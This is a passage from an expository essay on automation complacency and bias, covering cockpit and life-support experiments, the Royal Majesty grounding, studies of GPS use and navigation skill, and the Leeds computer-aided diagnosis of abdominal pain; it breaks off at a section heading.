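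Pilots were better at noticing errors when more was at stake. According to Wood, they were more likely to notice that the aircraft had failed to level off at the right altitude than to notice a radio error during cruise. This suggests that they were still checking and, at least to some extent, choosing what to check.

Later research on AI advice also suggests people rely on it less blindly when the task matters to them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. The evidence for bias was much weaker in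 studies that found it among experts doing realistic tasks.

Rates for motivated professionals may therefore be lower than those in the student experiments. They are unlikely to be zero, since the crews who shut down their engines were experts, and wrong suggestions have misled radiologists too.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention plays a central part in both. A busy person cannot watch everything, and an automatic system that has been working well seems the safest thing to ignore, so the person attends to tasks that are not automated. Usually nothing bad happens, so the person looks at the system even less and misses the problem when the system fails. If the system gives advice, the person accepts it without looking for evidence against it.

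An error does not show whether the person checked the aid's advice, so this is hard to test by counting errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulation that recorded what people checked. Participants supervised a space capsule's life-support system while an aid diagnosed its faults. To check a diagnosis, they had to click on hidden readings, each of which then appeared for ten seconds. Most diagnoses could be verified with two to four readings, so the researchers could tell who had checked fully.

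In earlier studies with this type of simulation, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Those who accepted it had generally not verified it properly, and only a minority of those who checked all the necessary readings made the error. This is good evidence that most commission errors in this task came from failing to check those readings.

But some people do check and still make the error. Manzey and colleagues found that some participants opened the readings that contradicted the aid and then discounted them. Others seemed to look at the readings without taking them in, which might also explain the pilots who believed they had seen signs of a fire.

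Two other findings fit the theory less well. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid reported just as much effort as students without it and tracked the target no better, so their tracking scores gave no sign that they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. And if competing demands cause people to stop checking, time pressure should increase automation bias, but *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

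### More automation and harder failures

Automation can do more or less of a task. A system can point out a fault, recommend a repair or carry out the repair. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do about it. Both aids helped when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the drop was larger with the aid that recommended an action.

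A 2014 meta-analysis looked for this pattern across 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It measured the relationship on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that performance always improved as automation increased. The average was .51 for routine work and −.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over by hand. People with more automation also knew less about the current state of the system (−.29). The harm seemed most likely to appear when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action.

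The participants' worse performance after a breakdown is more likely to come from losing track of what the system was doing, as Bainbridge expected of operators who have to take over suddenly, than from deskilling. They had used the automation for a fairly short time, and airline pilots largely retain their hand-flying skills even after years of automated flight.

More automation does not always make people check less. In Manzey's experiment with 56 engineering students, three aids of increasing scope all improved performance, and the students showed signs of complacency to a similar extent with each. Only the aid that carried out the repairs itself made it harder to go back to manual control. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, people with a more automated system, which acted unless they vetoed it, took over better after a breakdown than people whose system only made recommendations,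 apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the two groups were under different time pressure, and practice effects were strong, so the result is hard to interpret.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these carry over to complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot predict how people will perform in them by extrapolating from laboratory tasks. Studies of cars have also had mixed results. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, and others found about the same workload as in manual driving (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*). The trade-off is well supported as an average across simulations, but a designer cannot use it to predict how large the loss would be in a particular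 plant or vehicle.

### How often a reliable machine deserves a check

The main objection to this research is that missing a failure does not prove that someone was careless. A sensible person will rarely check a machine that rarely fails, and so will sometimes miss a failure. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). On this view, a researcher who wants to show complacency has to work out how often people ought to check and then show that they checked less.

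A simple calculation shows how the right frequency depends on reliability. Suppose that each check takes *c* minutes, that the machine fails once every *M* minutes on average, and that a failure causes *d* minutes of extra work for every minute it goes unnoticed. Someone who checks every *T* minutes spends *c*/*T* minutes on checking per minute of operation. A failure lasts *T*/2 minutes on average before the next check, so failures cost *dT*/(2*M*) per minute. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, which gives

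*T* = √(2*cM*/*d*).

If a check takes six seconds (*c* = 0.1) and each unnoticed minute causes five minutes of extra work (*d* = 5), the results are as follows.

| Average time between failures | Best time between checks | Failures noticed within one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 50% |
| 10,000 minutes (about a week) | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 1,000,000 minutes (about two years) | 200 minutes | 0.5% |

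When failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer, such as 20 minutes instead of two. If an experimenter allowed one minute to report a failure, a person who checked the more reliable machine every 20 minutes would miss 95% of its failures. However, if each minute that a failure went unnoticed did 100 times as much damage, the best interval for that machine would be two minutes. Rare failures can therefore justify frequent checks when they are as dangerous as a loss of airspeed.

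The 1993 experiment does not answer this objection, because it mainly measured how many failures people detected, which does not establish how often they should have looked. In Skitka's experiment, which addresses the objection better, students without the aid noticed nearly all of the six critical events and tracked the target about as well as students with it, so watching the gauges did not noticeably hurt their tracking. But the students with the aid had the higher total score. If every event matters equally, relying on the aid was better than ignoring it, though using its prompts and also checking the gauges would have been better still.

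Manzey and colleagues answer another part of the objection, because they could compare the readings each person opened with the readings needed for a full check. This comparison shows whether people verified a diagnosis, but not whether every diagnosis was worth the time needed to verify it.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* gives the most direct answer. It calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation and applied the result to earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they improved over time, which does not fit the idea that complacency caused their poor monitoring. Unlike in the formula above, the best strategy in this model was the same whatever the automation's reliability. The right amount of checking therefore has to be calculated for each task, taking its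 consequences into account.

A more recent experiment shows how hard it is to separate complacency from a reasonable saving of effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. This alone does not show bias, because a sensible person also checks less when checking takes more effort. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors, but they may have believed that the system was more accurate. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how accurate each person thought the system was and how much each mistake mattered.

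### What reduces the errors

Several obvious remedies have failed. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students use the same kind of aid, alone or in pairs. Some were told they could verify its instructions, some were told they must, and others were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

A second person made no significant difference, which is less surprising given that the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The "Verify" prompt and the order to verify made no significant difference either. Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 under the usual training and 3.3 among those told they must verify. Nothing reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that an instruction gives people a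 definite moment to check, whereas catching an event the aid has missed requires them to keep watching unprompted.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result fits the second conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the students who knew about the errors followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

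Accountability looks more promising, but it may be difficult to impose. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel accountable for how they used the automation, with no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so making pilots feel more accountable might not improve their checking.

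The evidence is better for letting people experience failures during training. In the life-support studies, people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without verifying them properly. In Manzey's second experiment, failures also affected people more strongly than a run of good advice did. But seeing a failure may not be enough to keep someone watching. Wood reports that people monitoring constantly reliable automation were still poor at detecting its failures after a catastrophic one.

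Varying the reliability worked in the 1993 experiment, but no airline would deliberately make its autopilot less reliable. Making checks easier is more practical. In the formula above, a check that takes a quarter of the time is worth doing twice as often. In the study of 2,784 people, participants also corrected more errors when doing so took less effort. Wood recommends that cockpit displays continuously show how hard the automation is working to keep the aircraft on target, so pilots can see trouble developing before the system reaches its limit and hands control back to them.

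## Satellite navigation at sea and on the road

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, drifted off its route for more than a day while its main display showed it on course. It ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's reconstruction of the voyage, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), shows how complacency can occur outside the laboratory.

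### The loose cable

A Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite radio signals and sent it to the autopilot, which corrected for wind and current to keep the ship on a programmed route. The receiver's antenna cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable had pulled far enough out of its connector to interrupt the signal, and about 20 minutes later the receiver lost the signal permanently. The investigators could not establish whether somebody had tripped over the cable or damaged it during maintenance.

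Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from the last known one, using its heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The receiver chirped for one second, displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small type, and marked its data as invalid. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers spent most of their time, and the installer had not connected an external alarm. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for the "invalid" mark, because they expected a GPS receiver that lost its satellites to stop sending usable positions.

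As a further safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But both positions now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The ship moved off its route by about half a nautical mile an hour on average.

### What the officers could have seen

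The officers had many chances to notice the error, most of them on the last evening.

| When | Available sign | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the voyage | "SOL" and "DR" on the GPS display | Copied positions from the display without noticing the letters |
| Most of the voyage | Different position on Loran-C, a separate system using radio stations on land | Made no deliberate comparison |
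| About 18:45–19:20 | A buoy on radar, near where they expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | Took it for that buoy without identifying it by eye |
| After about 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights, which the lookouts reported | Acknowledged the reports and took no action |
| By about 21:45 | No sign of the second buoy | Told the captain they had seen it |
| After about 22:10 | Blue and white water ahead | Acknowledged the report and took no action |

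The captain had ordered his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the electronic map and gave no independent check on the automation. The chief officer said he had compared GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. The difference should have been far larger by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking.

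The officers had good reasons to trust the system. It had been accurate for more than three years, and earlier interruptions had usually set off the position alarm and made the radar map jump. On this voyage the alarm stayed silent and the map moved smoothly. The second officer testified that he reported seeing the buoy, although he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He thought the radar might have failed to show it.

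Another alarm could have saved the ship. The officers normally set the depth alarm to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but it was still at zero, its setting for harbours. Set to three metres, it might have alerted them up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

The accident is weak evidence of deskilling. The captain had been at sea for 32 years, mostly on ships without this kind of integrated system. When the ship suddenly veered at about 22:20, he ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar, saw Nantucket less than ten miles away, checked the chart and ordered a hard right turn. The ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. The captain evidently still knew how to find his position without GPS, but until then he had seen no reason to do so. The crew failed to catch the error, and bad equipment design and a false report from the second officer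 made that failure worse.

### Walkers and drivers

Most people who use GPS never trained as navigators, but they may still learn less about the places they pass through or get worse at finding their way in new ones.

In 2008 Ishikawa and colleagues tested what people learned about six routes they walked in a real neighbourhood. One group used GPS, another used paper maps, and a third walked each route unaided after an experimenter had guided them along it once. The GPS group walked further and stopped more often than either of the others, though they were no worse at reaching their destinations. The GPS group was also worse than the third group at pointing back towards the start and drawing the route. But the third group had already walked each route once, an advantage few GPS users have in an unfamiliar town.

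The experiment shows that following a GPS device can leave people knowing less about a route, but not that it makes them worse navigators.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, looked for a more general effect. They estimated how many hours 50 regular drivers in Montreal had used GPS in their lives, then tested them without it in two virtual mazes. In one maze, participants learned which path in each of six neighbouring pairs held an object. The researchers then regrouped the paths into new pairs. Someone who had learned where an object lay in relation to the mountains or pyramids around the maze could still find it, but someone who had learned only "go left when I see the pyramids" would often go wrong.

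People who had used GPS more tended to rely less on the layout of the landmarks, notice fewer of them and draw poorer maps. The correlations were small, between about −.20 and −.26, so GPS use accounted for 4% to 7% of the variation in each score. Five of the 11 measures had a statistically significant correlation with lifetime GPS use.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back for a retest. It had not been part of the original plan, and many of the others had moved away or could not be reached. Among those who returned, people who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more steeply in their map drawings (r = −.52) and in their scores on the second test trial in the first maze (r = −.68). But with so few people, the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.91 to −.10, and on the first test trial the correlation was close to zero.

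Following the same people over time makes it less likely that the heavier users had simply started out worse. But a third factor, such as a new job or a move to another neighbourhood, could still have changed both how much people used GPS and how often they explored. Dahmani and Bohbot think GPS probably caused the decline, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so small a sample.

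The paper's main argument for this is that heavy users did not rate their sense of direction lower, so they had probably not turned to GPS to compensate for a weakness. But these ratings were a poor guide to performance. They had no significant relationship with any score in the second maze, and in the first maze people who rated themselves higher did worse on the last trial. Poor navigators could therefore have relied on GPS without rating themselves as poor.

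### Larger studies and a null result

*GPS use and navigation ability*, a review of 23 studies by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, combined the results of 18 of them. People who used GPS more knew slightly less about their surroundings (r = −.18) and rated their sense of direction lower (r = −.25). The average correlation between GPS use and wayfinding, meaning reaching a destination or retracing a route, was .07, but the range of uncertainty (−.28 to .41) is too wide to show whether GPS helps, harms or makes no difference.

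The experiments gave less consistent results than the correlational studies. All five studies that related people's GPS habits, or how long they looked at a GPS-like map, to their knowledge of an environment found that greater use went with poorer knowledge. Of six experiments in which researchers decided who used GPS, two found that users learned less, two found that they learned more on at least one measure, and two found no difference. This pattern is consistent with some of the correlation arising because weaker navigators choose GPS. However, the experiments were short and could have missed a loss that takes years to develop.

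In one of the studies reviewed by Miola and colleagues, Fajnerová and colleagues (2018) followed people for three months, tested their wayfinding before and after they used GPS, and found no effect. This study comes closer than the others to measuring a change in unaided performance, but Miola and colleagues judged it, along with four others, to be at high risk of bias.

Yavuz, He and colleagues tested a far larger group, about 820 American adults, in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (2024). The participants played Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game in which players study a map, close it and steer a boat to several places in order. Earlier research had found that scores in the game predict how well people find their way in the real world. The researchers measured reliance on GPS with nearly the same questionnaire that Dahmani and Bohbot used.

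They found no significant link between relying on GPS and taking a longer route. The test was sensitive enough to detect another small association, that people who spent more hours playing video games took shorter routes. However, most participants were under 35, and the researchers tested them only once, so they could not see whether anyone's navigation had changed. The game also gives people a map to remember, whereas Dahmani and Bohbot's mazes required them to build a picture from landmarks. Heavy GPS users may notice less of what they pass but still be able to follow a map.

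Miola's team also raised the possibility that people with weaker spatial abilities rely more on GPS, according to PsyPost's *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*. Both explanations could be true. Poor navigators may use GPS more and then get less practice.

How people use GPS may also matter. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, found that people who used GPS to orient themselves felt more dependent on it but scored higher on a map task. A driver who looks at the whole route before leaving sees how the streets fit together, which isn't necessary for following instructions like "turn right in 200 metres". The finding is another correlation, so good map readers may simply be more likely to use GPS to orient themselves.

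### What users gained

People generally find their way better while using GPS. Of the nine wayfinding experiments in Miola and colleagues' review, six found an advantage for it. Drivers, for example, made fewer errors with GPS than with printed directions, and people looking for places in an unfamiliar environment travelled a shorter distance than those who had only signs. People also got out of a virtual maze faster with GPS than without it. The two experiments that found a disadvantage, by Ishikawa in 2008 and 2019, compared GPS with paper maps for people on foot.

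These gains in aided performance matter most to people who navigate badly. Someone who used to avoid unfamiliar towns for fear of getting lost can now drive to a hospital appointment or a friend's new house. In a 2020 study by Dickerson, 91% of older adults who had driven four routes with GPS said it was useful for finding the way. Even if a poor navigator's mental map becomes slightly worse, they may still know more places than they would have without GPS, because they visit more of them. The laboratory studies did not test this, since all their participants visited the same places.

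### When the skill is worth keeping

For most drivers, losing some of this skill probably matters little. If 20 hours of practice saved a driver half an hour each time GPS failed, GPS would have to fail 40 times to make up for the time spent practising, and the driver could ask a passer-by for directions instead. Losing the skill matters more where a single GPS failure can kill. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of the Inuit, who traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and the stars. In parts of northern Canada, the direct route on a GPS device may be unsafe, and a traveller whose device breaks down may have nobody to ask.

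In 1998 the US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, in which sailors work out their position by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon. It brought the subject back in 2015 because of concern that an enemy could attack GPS or the computers that rely on it. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, who helped to run navigation teaching there, told the Capital Gazette that the Navy had abandoned the method because computers were so good, and had been left without a backup.

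A star sight is usually accurate to within a mile or two, which is crude compared with GPS but would have exposed the Royal Majesty's 17-mile error. But the ship's log recorded cloudy skies, and its officers already had a working backup in Loran-C. Teaching people another method helps when they know GPS has failed, but it does not make them compare the two when the display looks normal.

Deliberate interference makes it more valuable to be able to navigate without satellites and to notice when a receiver is wrong. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, so a receiver usually loses its position and the crew can see that it has. The crew then mainly needs unaided skill. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, and the receiver may go on showing a precise position that is wrong, so the crew has to notice the error before unaided skill can help.

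Interference has become common. IATA's flight data show that losses of GPS signal on airliners rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in flight operations, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. Airliners have other sensors, so their crews rarely have to go back to navigating by radio beacon alone. At sea, the maritime data company Windward estimated that interference affected about 970 ships a day in the Gulf region in June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran. A month earlier, the container ship MSC Antonia had run aground near Jeddah, and Windward's analysts blamed GPS interference based on tracking data.

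A tool's average reliability is a poor guide to this risk. A loose cable affects one ship, and others nearby can warn or help it. A jammer can affect every ship in a strait at once, and its operator can choose when and where mistakes will do the most harm. A navigator whose GPS has worked on 999 days out of 1,000 may therefore need the old skills most on the one day when nobody nearby has a reliable position either.

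After the Royal Majesty grounding, the NTSB recommended systems that compare several independent position receivers and warn the crew when they disagree. Comparing two GPS receivers would reveal a loose cable on one of them, but a spoofed signal could give both the same false position. The comparison therefore has to include a source that does not depend on satellites. The United States switched off one such source, Loran-C, in 2010, which leaves officers near a coast with the same checks the Royal Majesty's crew had available: radar, the depth of the water and the view from the window.

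## Computer diagnosis of abdominal pain in British hospitals

In the early 1970s, F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues built a program that calculated the likely cause of a patient's abdominal pain. A doctor first had to question and examine the patient and write down the findings. The program therefore left its users more of the work than a GPS receiver does, since a ship's officer can copy a position from the receiver without practising any navigation. Over the next twenty years, researchers tried the program in hospitals across Britain. Doctors who took part generally made better diagnoses, but the researchers disagreed about whether the program caused the improvement.

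Sudden abdominal pain is difficult to diagnose. About half of the patients who reach hospital with it have no identifiable serious cause, and doctors call their condition non-specific abdominal pain. Around a quarter have appendicitis. If a surgeon waits too long, the inflamed appendix may perforate, or burst, which makes the patient more likely to die. But surgeons who operate too readily will perform unnecessary operations. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006), a review for the National Health Service (NHS), reports that up to 25% of operations found nothing that required surgery, while delays led to perforation in about 20% of appendicitis cases.

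### How the program reached a diagnosis

The doctor filled in a form with about 36 items, such as the patient's age, where the pain had started and whether the abdomen was rigid. Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* explains that De Dombal's team had first tested the items, dropped those that different doctors interpreted differently, and carefully defined the rest. An assistant typed the answers into the computer, which compared them with a database of past patients and printed a probability for each of seven diagnoses, including non-specific pain. The program did significantly worse when the team used doctors' estimates of how common each symptom was in each disease instead of real patients' records.

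The calculation used Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the database holds 100 patients with appendicitis and 200 with non-specific pain. The pain moved from the navel to the lower right side in 70 of the first group and 20 of the second. If a new patient's pain has moved in this way, the database contains 90 similar patients, of whom 70 had appendicitis. The probability of appendicitis therefore rises from 33% to 70/90, or 78%. Written out as Bayes' rule, the calculation is

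P(appendicitis, given that the pain moved) = (0.70 × 1/3) / (0.70 × 1/3 + 0.10 × 2/3) = 0.78.

The program then used 78% as the starting point for the next item on the form. If tenderness on the lower right side is twice as common in appendicitis as in non-specific pain, finding it doubles the odds of appendicitis from 7:2 to 7:1, a probability of 88%. This step assumes that among patients with the same disease, those whose pain has moved are no more likely than the others to be tender there. If the two signs usually occur together, the program counts the same evidence twice and gives too high a probability.

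The answer also depends on how common each disease is at the hospital. In the first Leeds trial, 28% of patients had appendicitis, compared with only 6% in a large study that Liu and colleagues reviewed. With a starting probability of 6%, the same shift in the pain raises the probability of appendicitis to only 31%. A program that used Leeds figures in such a hospital would raise many false alarms.

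### The program against the doctors

De Dombal's team tested the program on 304 patients admitted to a surgical unit in Leeds between January and December 1971. They did not show its diagnoses to the treating doctors, because that might have influenced treatment. The program's most probable diagnosis matched the final one, usually made at operation, in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6% of cases. Registrars, surgeons in training, were right in 77.0%, and the more junior house surgeons in 72.2%.

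Most of the difference came from distinguishing appendicitis from non-specific pain. The program recognised 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis and wrongly assigned six patients with non-specific pain to that group. The senior doctors recognised 75 and wrongly assigned 27. The program combined the evidence better than the doctors did, but it still needed a doctor, in this case a registrar, to collect that evidence at the bedside.

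The program did much worse elsewhere. For *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), Sutton tested a Bayesian program for abdominal pain on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version was right in 56% to 62%. Doctors at each hospital were right in 65% of cases, and Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

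Part of the explanation may be where the tests took place and who ran them. Liu and colleagues found that diagnostic tools for abdominal pain were considerably more accurate at the site where they were developed than at other hospitals, and more accurate when their developers evaluated them. In 13 studies that compared tools with unaided doctors, the tools gave 38% fewer false alarms for appendicitis but may have missed more cases. A doctor could reasonably use such a tool to confirm appendicitis, but not to rule it out.

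### Doctors who improved during the trial

The Leeds doctors themselves improved during the trial. In a 1974 report on 552 patients, de Dombal's team found that the share of inflamed appendices that perforated before surgery had fallen from 36% to 4%. The share rose back towards its old level after the trial ended. A 1975 report found that the doctors' unaided diagnostic accuracy also improved, from 73% to 84%, but fell back when they stopped getting feedback from the computer.

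The doctors are unlikely to have improved by copying the program, since in at least the first 304 cases they did not see its answer before deciding. But they had to collect the same findings from every patient, and they knew that their diagnoses were being recorded and would be compared with the outcome. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) used a similar arrangement in the Leeds emergency department. Doctors diagnosed 1,196 patients using a structured case sheet, the computer analysed the same cases afterwards, and the doctors regularly received both sets of results. Before the study they had correctly diagnosed 40% of patients with surgical disorders, and this figure rose.

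The return to the old level makes it more likely that something in the trial caused the improvement. If surgery in Leeds had been getting better anyway, the gain should have lasted. But the 4% is uncertain, because only about a quarter of the patients had appendicitis, so a few perforations more or less would have changed it considerably.

The same reversal is evidence against a lasting gain in skill, since doctors who had learned to diagnose better should have continued to do so. But junior doctors in British hospitals changed posts about every six months, so many of those working after the trial may never have received the feedback, and those who had improved may have taken their skill to another hospital. De Dombal's team measured the unit's results, but settling the question would have required following individual doctors into their next posts.

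De Dombal was more confident in public. *Computer has answers to stomach aches*, a July 1986 article in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reports him as saying that doctors could not lose their skills or come to rely on the computer too much, and that their decisions improved even after they stopped using it. He explained the improvement by saying that "the computer forces the doctor to ask all the right questions". His team's reports from the 1970s fit that explanation but not his claim that the improvement lasted.

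The gain could last where hospitals kept using the system. McAdam and colleagues reported in 1990 that Airedale General Hospital in Yorkshire had kept its improvement for a decade. Many groups of junior doctors must have come and gone in that time, so the first users' enthusiasm cannot fully explain the improvement. The result does not show how well those doctors would have done without the system.

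### Eight hospitals

The largest study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986), tested whether other hospitals could get the same benefit. Adams, Chan and colleagues followed 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight hospitals, before and after each installed the program on a desktop computer. By then the database held records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries.

| | Before | With the system |
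|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis was correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis after tests was correct | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendices that had perforated | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Patients put at risk by a bad decision | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Patients who died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the fall in deaths, which could easily have been chance.

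Some of the rise in accuracy came from doctors leaving fewer diagnoses blank. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the first doctor left the diagnosis blank in 14% of cases before the study but only about 2% during it. Among patients who did get a diagnosis, the share of correct ones rose from about 53% to about 67%, which is still a large improvement but smaller than the headline increase.

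The program was right in 68.2% of the cases entered into it, or just over 70% when Adams and colleagues added the cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter. Doctors using the system therefore did about as well as the program alone, much like the students in Skitka's simulated cockpit. This does not show that the doctors followed the program, because the doctors and the program may have been right about different patients. Adams and colleagues wrote that users had not fallen "under the spell" of the computer, but they did not count how often doctors gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one from the program.

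A change in the mix of hospitals may explain part of the rise. Whipps Cross Hospital in London contributed 40% of the patients in the first period and 28% in the second, and Brighton contributed none in the first period. Liu and colleagues objected to pooling what were in effect eight separate studies with different designs. The change in mix is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because Adams and colleagues found similar trends in each hospital that had earlier figures.

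The measure of accuracy may also have favoured the system. A first diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the diagnosis at discharge. If a patient had an operation, a pathologist could examine the appendix. But many patients went home without surgery, and the first doctor's opinion may have influenced their discharge diagnosis. A form that made the first diagnosis clearer could then have increased agreement between the two diagnoses without making either more accurate. The fall in perforations is harder to explain this way, because a surgeon can see whether an appendix has burst.

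Together, the before-and-after studies give good evidence that introducing the whole package improved care, because similar gains appeared in several hospitals and, in Leeds, faded when the trial ended. But De Dombal was an author of most of these studies, and their designs give much weaker evidence about which part of the package caused the improvement.

### The form, the program and the feedback

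Adams and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the improvement in four of their hospitals. They divided 112 doctors into groups that used the form alone, with the program, with feedback on their own performance, or with both. The form alone raised accuracy by 11 points, from 45.7% to 56.7%, and adding the program raised it about eight more, to 64.8%. Accuracy reached at least 68% in every hospital where doctors had all three.

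A paper form can improve a diagnosis by reminding a busy junior doctor to ask whether the pain has moved and to examine the abdomen thoroughly. It also has a space for the diagnosis, so the doctor has to choose one. Neither effect requires a computer, and both keep the doctor practising the parts of the job that the program could not do.

The developers tested whether doctors needed the program at the bedside. In *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991) compared methods of support at Whipps Cross and Airedale, using records of 12,506 patients. Doctors with forms and the program's advice did better than doctors with only forms. Doctors with forms and a computer-based teaching package did at least as well as those who got the program's advice on each patient.

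This is the closest the Leeds research came to showing upskilling. The doctors learned from a computer and then diagnosed real patients without its advice, although they still had the form. But de Dombal and colleagues compared groups of doctors over different periods, so those with the teaching package may have differed from the others in ability or experience.

In a 1992 study of 40 doctors and 5,193 emergency patients, Wellwood and colleagues looked more closely at where the benefit arose. Liu and colleagues reanalysed the results.

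| Support for the doctors | Patients admitted to hospital | Appendicitis cases recognised at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 28.4% |
| Form | 38.2% | 42.4% |
| Form and program | 38.5% | 47.9% |
| Form, program and monthly feedback | 34.2% | 45.6% |

Doctors with the form admitted fewer patients than doctors with no support, so fewer people spent a night in hospital for pain that would have gone away by itself. Adding the program made no difference to admissions. Admissions were lower still among doctors who also had monthly feedback meetings. Once Liu and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the groups did not differ significantly in recognising appendicitis. Perforations and unnecessary operations did not differ significantly either.

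Liu and colleagues classed this as a randomised trial, and it was the only study of the effects on patients to meet their standard. But its figures match those for Whipps Cross in the 1986 study almost exactly. The doctors without support admitted 689 of 1,610 patients, and Whipps Cross had admitted 689 of 1,611 before it installed the system. The other three groups had 1,332 admissions among 3,583 patients, the same totals as Whipps Cross after installation. The group without support therefore almost certainly consisted of patients seen at Whipps Cross before the system arrived. If so, the evidence that the form helped again comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the study examines one of the eight hospitals in more detail but does not provide independent confirmation.

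The comparisons among the three supported groups avoid this problem. They suggest that the program added little benefit beyond that of the form, at least for admissions. But doctors given the program did not always use it, and they had its answer before making their diagnosis in only 39% of cases. The study therefore measured the effect of offering doctors the program, which may be smaller than the effect of reading its advice every time.

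Sutton went further in a review of the research, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), criticising the studies for poor design and selective reporting and describing the program as less accurate than doctors. Sutton accepted that patients had fared better after hospitals introduced the program, but credited the structured forms and the regular audit of doctors' results. The 1986 and 1991 studies suggest that the program also helped, since doctors diagnosed better with the form and the program than with the form alone. But the form produced the largest single gain in the 1986 study, and the teaching package could replace the program's advice on individual patients.

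A form alone does not always improve diagnosis. Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson (2015), in *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance*, reported on 3,073 patients at Mora Hospital in Sweden, where doctors recorded symptoms and signs on a structured schedule between 1997 and 2000. The first diagnosis was correct in 54% of cases, compared with 58% of 790 cases the year before. This too is a before-and-after comparison, so the schedule may not have caused the small decline, but the result shows that hospitals cannot count on the 11-point gain that Adams and colleagues found.

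### Why hospitals stopped using the program

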